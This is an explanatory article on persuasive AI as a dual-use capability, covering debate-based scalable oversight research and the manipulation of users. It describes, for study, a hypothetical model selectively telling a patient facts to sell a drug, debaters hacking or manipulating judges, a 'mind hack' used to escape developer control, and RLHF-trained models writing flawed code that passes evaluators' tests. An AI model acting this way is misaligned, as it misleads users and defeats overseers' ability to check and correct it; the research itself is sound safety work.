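# Persuasive AI as a dual-use capability: debate-based oversight and the manipulation of users

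## Why is persuasive skill in AI called dual-use?

Most AI researchers use "persuasion" broadly, to mean changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. Persuasive AI fits the label easily. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, points out that a system that can talk people out of harmful conspiracy theories, or into giving up smoking, could also steer their votes, draw them into a cult or swindle them.

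AI safety researchers use the term for a narrower reason. One of their main proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors involves training those systems to win arguments.

### Training a model to win arguments

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains why it is needed by sorting tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. In still harder tasks, the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to spot even with an explanation, so ordinary human feedback is not enough.

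In debate-based oversight, two models argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. The judge is a person or a weaker model and knows less than the debaters. Researchers often create this gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. Protocols vary, and in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) the judge can talk to the debaters between turns. To see how much the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge must decide from that alone.

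The dual-use argument then goes as follows.

1. Debate rewards a model for convincing a judge.
2. A model that trains on this reward gets better at whatever convinces judges.
3. Some of what convinces a judge will also convince a customer, a voter or a patient.
4. Convincing people is what a manipulator needs to do, whether or not the claim is true.
5. So work on oversight may end up supplying the manipulator.

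In an invented case, a model has to argue before a judge that a patient with chronic back pain should take a new drug. In the trial, pain eased for six in ten patients on the drug and four in ten on a placebo, and one in fifty on the drug developed liver damage. The model first tells the judge that the drug eased pain for six in ten patients. Its opponent has read the same trial and brings up the placebo group and the liver damage. The model then has to reply, perhaps by showing that a monthly blood test catches the damage early. The judge never read the trial but learns most of what matters for the decision, because each side was trying to win.

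The same model could also talk to the patient directly in a chat window. It again opens with the six-in-ten figure, but this time nobody mentions the placebo group. When she says she is frightened of surgery, the model replies that some people with her condition end up having an operation. Everything it tells her is true, and she asks her doctor for the drug. The model has used the same skills as before (choosing the strongest fact, wording it for a non-expert, answering an objection before it is raised), but without an opponent.

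Irving and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a subsection headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", where they admitted that training for maximum convincingness sounds a lot like training for deception. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concluded that this would make things worse because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to reward, so the two models could collude on consistent lies. They hoped that in a well-played debate, being convincing would mean "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship".

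Step 3 is the weakest step, because audiences differ. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) present a system for American competitive policy debate, where specialist judges expect long quotations from sources and a reply to every point. They contrast it with IBM's earlier Project Debater, which addressed lay audiences and relied relatively more on emotion and the speaker's credibility. A model that has learned to persuade specialist debate judges might do poorly with a worried patient. But scalable oversight is meant for judges who lack the expertise to evaluate the subject themselves, and they are more like the patient than like the specialists.

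People who train debaters mostly concede the risk. According to the ethics statement of *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), persuasion "can incentivize deceptive strategies", and someone could misuse the method to train manipulative models. Whether skill at persuading judges carries over to users is an empirical question. In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) still listed the connection between debate and behaviours such as persuasion and deception as future work, with the hope that debate would reduce them.

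### What the terms mean

| Term | Meaning | In the drug case |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair or unfair means | The patient asks for the drug after the chat |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by relevant reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject | The model gives her the benefit, placebo and liver figures and lets her weigh them |
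| Manipulation | Influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their biases or otherwise bypassing their judgement | The model plays on her fear of surgery |
| Deception | Manipulation that works by causing false beliefs | The model tells her that the drug has no serious side effects |
| Covert persuasion | Persuasion whose aim the persuader hides from the listener | The manufacturer pays for the chat, and the model poses as a neutral adviser |

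Writers differ on whether "persuasion" includes manipulation. Simon uses the word only for giving reasons and treats manipulation as separate. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, include manipulation because people or models told to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair methods. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body.

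Covert persuasion and manipulation overlap, but they are not the same. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) focuses on models whose stated intent is to help or inform but whose real objective, which the user has no reason to suspect, is to sell an upgrade or keep the user talking. Plenty of manipulation is open, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Conversely, a model with a hidden sponsor could in principle give the patient every relevant figure. She would then have good reasons for her choice, though she would presumably still want to know who the sponsor was.

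### The hard case: true facts, selectively told

There is little dispute that outright lies count as manipulation, but Jones and Bergen think there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Their example is using facts selectively to support a case, which the model also did in the chat with the patient.

Medical ethics has an older version of the problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, although the two statements carry the same information. A surgeon who picks the first statement could be accused of manipulating the patient. A common defence is that the surgeon has to put one of the figures first, so some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into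 each other, but that this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door. This reply works for framing but settles less about omission, since anyone who speaks briefly leaves most things out, and a debater with a few hundred words leaves out nearly everything.

The philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about the patient's case. If manipulation means bypassing reason, the model may not have manipulated her, at least by citing the six in ten, because she reasoned throughout, though from a poor sample of the facts. Robert Noggle's account handles the case better. He treats manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, and he counts attention among the things that can go wrong. On that view, the pitch is manipulative if it fixes her attention on the six in ten when the liver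 damage matters more to her choice. But applying this account requires someone to judge which facts matter most, and people arguing about medicine or politics may disagree about exactly that.

Many accounts also require that the manipulator intends to mislead or knows that the reasons are bad, and researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem for deception by focusing on behaviour. They call deception strategic when a system can produce true output but selectively gives misleading output where rewards or instructions favour it. The same test would work for omissions. A model could first be asked to inform the patient, then be rewarded for her agreement. If it leaves out the liver figure only in the second case, the omission serves to persuade her.

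Some researchers train models to choose which information to reveal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to improve strategic information disclosure in simulations, and its ethics statement acknowledges "dual-use risks". The paper draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the receiver knows the rule and can allow for it. Selective truth-telling looks fairly benign under those conditions, but a patient talking to a chatbot doesn't know what rule the model follows.

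### Judging by process or by outcome

One way to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion is by how the influence works. El-Sayed and colleagues call a model's output manipulative when it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition does not require that the person end up worse off. The harm, which they call process harm, is the damage to the person's autonomy.

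The alternative is to ask whether the influence hurts anyone. The EU's AI Act does roughly this, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Some philosophers include a similar condition in their definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill's, for instance, covers influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically run against their self-interest.

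The outcome test and the process test can disagree in either direction. If the one-sided pitch persuades the patient to take the drug and her back improves, little is wrong by the outcome test, but the model still wronged her by the process test. If the model instead gives her every figure, and she chooses carefully but turns out to be the one in fifty who is harmed, she has been harmed without being manipulated. El-Sayed and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which someone follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

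They prefer to address the process of persuasion rather than its outcomes, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is underweight. They also expect a harmful process to lead to harmful outcomes, since people make worse choices when something has interfered with their judgement. Their paper describes six groups of persuasive mechanisms and ranks them by risk of harm, with deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting at the top and personalisation at the bottom. Altering the environment in which a person chooses, which includes cherry-picking, ranks in the middle.

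According to a footnote in the same paper, sound arguments in technical language that the listener cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion and veer towards manipulation in disguise. This is awkward for debate, because judges in scalable oversight are by design people or models that may struggle to follow the arguments.

In a follow-up from the same company, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) try to measure both sides. They count how often a model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm, and record how far people's beliefs and behaviour change, as a proxy for outcome harm. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people, which makes it less likely that policing the process will also prevent harmful outcomes. Instead of talking to the model, the control group read information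 cards that the researchers had chosen to favour one option. The experiment therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information.

For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the process of persuasion is a more practical test than its outcomes, because transcripts are available before release and most harms appear only afterward. But reading transcripts only helps if the readers notice the manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that much of it works without people being aware of it, so the people rating a model's answers may miss it or even reward it, as with flattery.

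### Barnes's essay and the cheap signal

Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), based heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, is the best-known early statement of this training problem. Barnes had run experiments in which human debaters argued over counterintuitive physics questions, but the essay is mainly about persuasive AI in wider society, such as companions, assistants, tutors and propaganda.

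Barnes's central technical point is that feedback on persuasiveness is easier to get than feedback on correctness. To train a model to persuade, a developer can "just ask labellers if they were persuaded", which is cheap and almost immediate. To train it to explain correctly, the developer needs experts in the subject to check its explanations. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid participants. A company can also build a persuasive model without intending to, because an assistant trained on naive customer feedback will tend to tell customers what they want to hear.

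Later work supports parts of this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that training on human approval teaches models an authoritative tone that fools raters into approving wrong answers. Jones and Bergen add that the rater could be a language model, since other researchers have found that models' judgements of persuasiveness correlate fairly well with people's. One reader who replied to Barnes thought the gap would be widest in philosophy, where it is as easy as in any other field to ask whether an argument convinced someone, but very hard to say what would make it correct.

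Barnes was less sure of the threat than people who cite her sometimes suggest. She noted that evolution should have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers, and that political persuasion through brief contact seemed to have small effects. She also noted that what people say straight after a conversation is an easy signal to collect, but may not be what they believe or what they will act on a week later. She put the chance of highly competent persuasion arriving well before AI capable of long-range strategic planning at 15%, though she called her figures "very made-up". She judged the problem perhaps ten times smaller than the standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals of their own.

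She recommended narrowing the gap by making it easier to train models to explain things correctly. Debate is one attempt at that, and El-Sayed and colleagues list it among the possible remedies for manipulation, with AI debaters trained to flag manipulative behaviour in other systems. Yet debate still uses the same easily collected signal, since the judge reports only which side was more convincing. It relies on the opposing debater to make that judgment accurate.

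## How is arguing to win supposed to help a weaker judge?

An opponent can only keep the judge's verdict accurate if false answers are easier to attack than to defend. Irving and colleagues designed a game around this idea. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They are free to give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
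4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each model trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who decided at this point would pick Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska the better choice. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

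The debate leaves out a lot, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and Hawaii. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali had already beaten the answer she started with. All the possible points, replies and replies to replies form a tree that is far too large to show a person, so the debate follows a single path through it.

That path can stand for the whole tree because each debater picks the move it expects to hurt the other most. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end and reasonably infer that the winner is the better player. But this inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob had never heard of the expedited service, the judge would have settled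 on Alaska.

The game also differs from the competitive debating described earlier, in which judges expect a reply to every point. Here a debater needs to refute only one. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob.

### Why lying should be harder

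The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Another of Irving and colleagues' examples shows why this might be true. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice says the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to account for the green, so he says the dog is playing in grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit everything else in the picture, and it gives Alice something else to check. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the rules allow Alice to reveal to the judge.

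The pixel matters because Bob cannot fake it. A debate about whether a coin landed heads would not be useful if the judge never saw the coin.

If the claim is true, honest debating should be a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A debater that started lying would lose more often, because its opponent would expose the lies. Irving and colleagues hope that ordinary training methods can find this equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

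"AI Safety via Debate" treats its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as an empirical question, and it describes ways training could go wrong even if the claim holds. Two honest debaters who no longer encounter lies might forget how to refute them, and one could then return to lying and win for a while. On hard questions, the judge has to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it, or the debaters will have an incentive to bluff. But if pleading ignorance always works, the debates become useless.

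### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to gauge how much a weak judge could gain from debate. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). Working alone, this judge can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one model proposes solutions, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. When two models, Alice and Bob, debate, Alice wins if she can make a statement to which Bob has no good reply, and each further exchange can extend the range of questions the judge can answer. If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial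 amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a debate works. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice claims 78,499. She also has to say how many lie below 500,000 and how many lie above. If those two counts add up to her total, at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice has to split that one too, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime.

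Irving and colleagues say that this is an analogy. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. It also assumes the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, while human judges have biases and do not apply a fixed rule. Still, the result suggests that a judge's weakness need not limit what debate can supervise, provided the judge is good enough at answering the small question left at the end.

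### Judges who believe what they want to hear

People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, which is known as belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may never change the judge's mind, because he has only one line of argument and it may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

Irving and colleagues suggest dealing with judges' biases by taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who show less bias, training judges, or keeping debate to questions that people judge well. But a vote will not remove a bias that most people share. Debaters will also learn to influence the judge's beliefs, which helps only if reducing a bias is easier than amplifying it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic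 errors in scalable oversight generally.

A judge may also fail to understand the dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says a particular lemma is the first mistake. Bob defends it by breaking it into smaller steps, until they disagree about one inference that the judge can check from its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Alice cannot move her objection elsewhere, because she has committed to where the *first* mistake is. They expect this to leave readers uneasy, since a step might look valid and hide a flaw. They would accept a judge who honestly gives up, but they write that "successful lies could be disastrous".

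### Text that manipulates the judge directly

Instead of arguing, a sufficiently capable model might find words that get a person to do something dangerous. Irving and colleagues call this a mind hack. They doubt that one short sentence could do it, so they propose keeping statements short enough that a hack would take several. That gives the opponent time to point out the attempt and win. Developers might also notice a hack if, for instance, whichever model spoke first suddenly started winning every debate.

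These protections work best against clumsy early attempts. They don't cover a model that waits until its first hack is good enough to free it from the developers' control. The opponent's warning comes after the judge has read the manipulative text, so it only helps if the judge can still weigh the warning.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found a difficulty that can arise even when the judge is neither biased nor gullible. In experiments with human debaters and physics questions, they had already found fixes for several dishonest tactics, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant. Cross-examination, their fix for this tactic, saves a copy of the debater when the statement is made. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute. In theory, cross-examination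 extends debate to a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

Researchers could not fix a flaw they named the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater makes an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can locate the error. For example, suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows that there is an error but has only an even chance of picking the false assertion. Alice can split each assertion in the same way, and after ten rounds the error is in one of 1,024 small claims. Anyone who checks one of them at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

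Prime numbers give a more concrete example. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors in this range, none in the next, and so on. Bob can run the test and be sure that she is wrong. But to say which range contains a factor, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more troubled by the physics questions, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them that looked much like honest ones. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

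Judges cannot reject every long argument in which a single error would be fatal, since some true answers depend on such arguments. A dishonest debater can attack a sound one by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is sound, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls probably sound and the other calls probably flawed. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with that power, which is much less than PSPACE. They also noted that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step in any reasonable time.

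### Doubly-efficient debate

Later protocols try to limit how much work an honest debater has to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if its opponent has no limit. The number of human judgements also stays fixed however long the task is. If a model drafts a legal contract, a human might have to judge only a few sentences, because the debaters find the place where they disagree.

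However, the model must be able to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the written-out argument can be too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to go back to breaking the problem into parts and exploring only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

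### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true, not find the false one. Alice then picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she has the direction right. In the middle rounds, the error is the mismatch between Bob's estimate for a claim and his later estimates for its parts. In the last round, a human judgement determines the error.

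Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and Alice earns very little. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Bob therefore benefits when nobody can find the flaw, whereas Alice did under the earlier rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, as long as each round has few subclaims.

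Bob can also cast doubt on true subclaims, so an honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the claim still holds when up to a sixth of all the studies have critical flaws. A long mathematical proof is not stable, because one false step can ruin it.

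The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true. This is safe, but it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones. It is also unknown how many useful questions have stable arguments. Evidence that looks plentiful may not be independent, as when ten studies rely on the same faulty data. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) says that debate may not work for some tasks, partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

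The theory is also still changing. A July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper corrects an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Guan and Hou trained language models on the protocol and report misaligned incentives in *When Debate Fails*, even though they matched the rewards to the theory.

### What the safety case assumes about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The argument depends on four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the agent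 keeps answering this way after deployment, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The second claim depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as when people accept a false claim because it appeals to their biases or emotions. A model that imitates human judges would do most of the judging. The case therefore has to set a limit both on how far people are systematically wrong and on how far the model's verdicts differ from theirs. In mathematics, researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers, but this may not carry over to other fields, and nobody knows how low the error has to be. The judge model might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

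Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. They leave out questions that involve value judgements and choose AI research partly because they expect people to be less biased there. They also need evidence that debaters aren't holding back good counterarguments, since an opponent that could expose a lie doesn't help the judge if it stays silent. No one yet has a robust way to get this evidence, and Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

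*Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for biased judges. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which. One debater, Bob, may overrule the human answer on up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only with an argument that holds up despite that many errors.

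But anyone who makes this assumption has to specify which questions it covers. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet but on most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. Irving acknowledges this problem. Developers could look at the questions that debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

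### A contest of manipulation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more basic objection in response to the safety case. He found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would explain subtle truths to the judge. He thought they were more likely to pull the judge back and forth by manipulation.

A debater faced with a mind hack will do whatever wins. Irving and colleagues expected it to point out the manipulation, but counter-manipulation might win more often. Zero-sum scoring doesn't prevent this, because it rewards a debater for winning by any means the judge fails to penalise. People's sense of a good argument developed through dealing with other people, and a model that can search through far more arguments than a human speaker is more likely to find ones that sound right but are wrong.

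One of the safety case's authors replied that they were also unsure and wanted to see what experiments showed. They thought that recursive debate, where debaters keep narrowing the dispute to a smaller part of the argument, would favour honesty more than ordinary human debate does. A debater can lose on a single inconsistency or manipulative move and cannot bury it among many other claims. This is a good answer if the judge can recognise the move once someone points it out. Byrnes also expects AI to go quickly from capable enough to help to radically superhuman, whereas the safety case assumes an only slightly superhuman system. The two sides are therefore partly discussing different gaps in ability between debater and judge.

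Experiments so far involve much smaller gaps between debater and judge than the one Byrnes has in mind, and their results partly support both sides. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports both more accurate proposals and judge hacking. *Debate with self-play Best-of-N optimization* found that extra rounds of debate helped in settings where the debaters had begun to exploit the judge.

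### No debater has to lie

Another reason Irving and colleagues expected honesty is that their rules never require a debater to defend a falsehood. Unlike a barrister, who argues for whichever client they have, Alice and Bob choose their own answers. If both think Bali is best, both can say so. The developer therefore does not explicitly train a model to deceive. If true answers are easier to defend, models that are free to choose should learn to choose them.

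Many later experiments drop this feature and assign each debater a side, usually one correct answer and one wrong one. Irving and colleagues also did so in their first experiment, on images of handwritten digits. They reasoned that if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play optimally would adopt it. Assigning sides also guarantees a lie to refute, which matters especially with human debaters, who may prefer to tell the truth whatever the incentives.

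However, the two designs measure different things. Assigned sides show how well an honest debater does against one determined to lie, but not how often a model would choose to lie if it could pick its own answer. Training models with assigned sides also rewards them for successfully defending wrong answers, which the original rules were meant to avoid.

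## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

In early experiments, people debated each other for one or two turns, and judges got no better at answering reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results from longer debates between people, but not when GPT-4 did the debating. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between models helped judges, and that it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Most later work builds on this result. But when a model argued alone, judges were wrong more often the more persuasive it was.

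### Stories the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used its science-fiction stories, which are typically around 5,000 words long, and kept two answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A judge who guesses is therefore right half the time. A debate runs as follows:

1. Two copies of a model read the story. One has to defend the right answer and the other the wrong one.
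2. In each round, both write up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing.
3. They can quote the story. A program checks each quotation and marks it as verified if it matches the text exactly.
4. After three rounds, a judge who has never seen the story reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In the consultancy version, the judge can question a single model. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one, because a real supervisor would not know whether the consultant was right.

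| What the judge sees | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and having the full story. Human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those.

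When human judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. This is fairly encouraging, since better debaters would make these mistakes less often.

### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive mainly through best-of-N sampling. A model writes N candidate arguments (16, for example), and a second model, which like the judge cannot see the story, selects the one it rates most persuasive. This process doesn't directly reward truth, because the second model isn't told which answer is right.

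They then entered 20 debaters, built from four language models, in a tournament and rated them with Elo, the system used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is correct whenever the copy defending the right answer wins, so accuracy depends on the gap between the two ratings, not on how high they are. If the rating for right answers is 50 points higher, the judge is correct 57% of the time, and if it is 100 points higher, the judge is correct 64% of the time. If better arguing added 200 points to both ratings, accuracy would not change. In the tournament, the ratings for right answers rose more than the ratings for wrong ones as debaters improved, so judges became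 more accurate.

A lone consultant has no opponent, so the calculation changes. Half the time the consultant is right, and the judge should believe it. Half the time it is wrong, and the judge should not:

accuracy = ½ × (rate of convincing when right + 1 − rate of convincing when wrong).

Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is ½ × (80% + 60%), or 70%. If a more persuasive consultant raises these rates to 90% and 70%, accuracy falls to ½ × (90% + 30%), or 60%, because the consultant gains 10 points when it is right and 30 when it is wrong.

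Khan and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. They suggest that ordinary training leaves models better at defending true answers than false ones, so best-of-N can improve arguments for false answers more, possibly by finding deceptive ones. A debater defending a wrong answer has the same room to improve, but its opponent improves too.

This explanation also points to a weakness in the debate result. The models had been through training that encourages honesty, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, which might be much better at defending falsehoods.

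### A judge that agrees too easily

The contrast with consultancy is partly due to the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Even if such a judge believes every consultant who is right, it must also believe at least four in five of those who are wrong, which limits its accuracy to 60%. One of Arnesen's co-authors called the judge "way too exploitable by consultancy" in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In a debate, the judge has to reject one side every time, so a tendency to agree does less damage.

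Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge on human verdicts so that it would be less agreeable and better at estimating its own confidence. More persuasive debaters still improved this judge's accuracy, while more persuasive consultants had no detectable effect on it. Khan and colleagues' finding in favour of debate has so far held up better than their finding that persuasive consultants make judges less accurate.

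A model can learn to mislead people without being assigned a wrong answer, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Consultancy may therefore be a fairer comparison than it seems, even though no developer would deliberately assign a chatbot the wrong answer half the time. The study compared how accurately people evaluated a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which a model learns from people's approval. The training used ordinary rewards, not ones designed to be easy to exploit.

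The trained models became better at making wrong answers look right. In programming tasks, they wrote partly incorrect programs that passed all of the evaluators' tests. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Wen and colleagues warn that models built to deceive on purpose are a poor benchmark for methods of detecting this kind of misleading work.

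### Training debaters on their own debates

Best-of-N only selects from what a model would already write. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the debater itself, the small open model Llama 3 8B, on questions about QuALITY stories. It first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, and then debated copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, splitting the debate into two branches. The judge's confidence at the end of each branch was the score for the speeches that led there.

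Training then made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech, by an amount that depended on the difference in scores. If one speech left the judge 70% confident in the debater's answer and the other left it 60% confident, the model was trained to prefer the first about two times in three.

During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. The accuracy gain is small, but it is encouraging for oversight, where the right answers may be unknown, because the training never used them.

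Training led the debater to quote 96% more words from the story. The trained consultant seems to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both on GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The debaters' win rates under the two judges were closely correlated (0.98), but the consultants' were less so (0.51). The consultant had apparently learned what worked on one judge. The debater's skill was more general, so it might also work on users, although much of it consisted of quoting the source.

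Their other comparisons help explain where debate's advantage comes from:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
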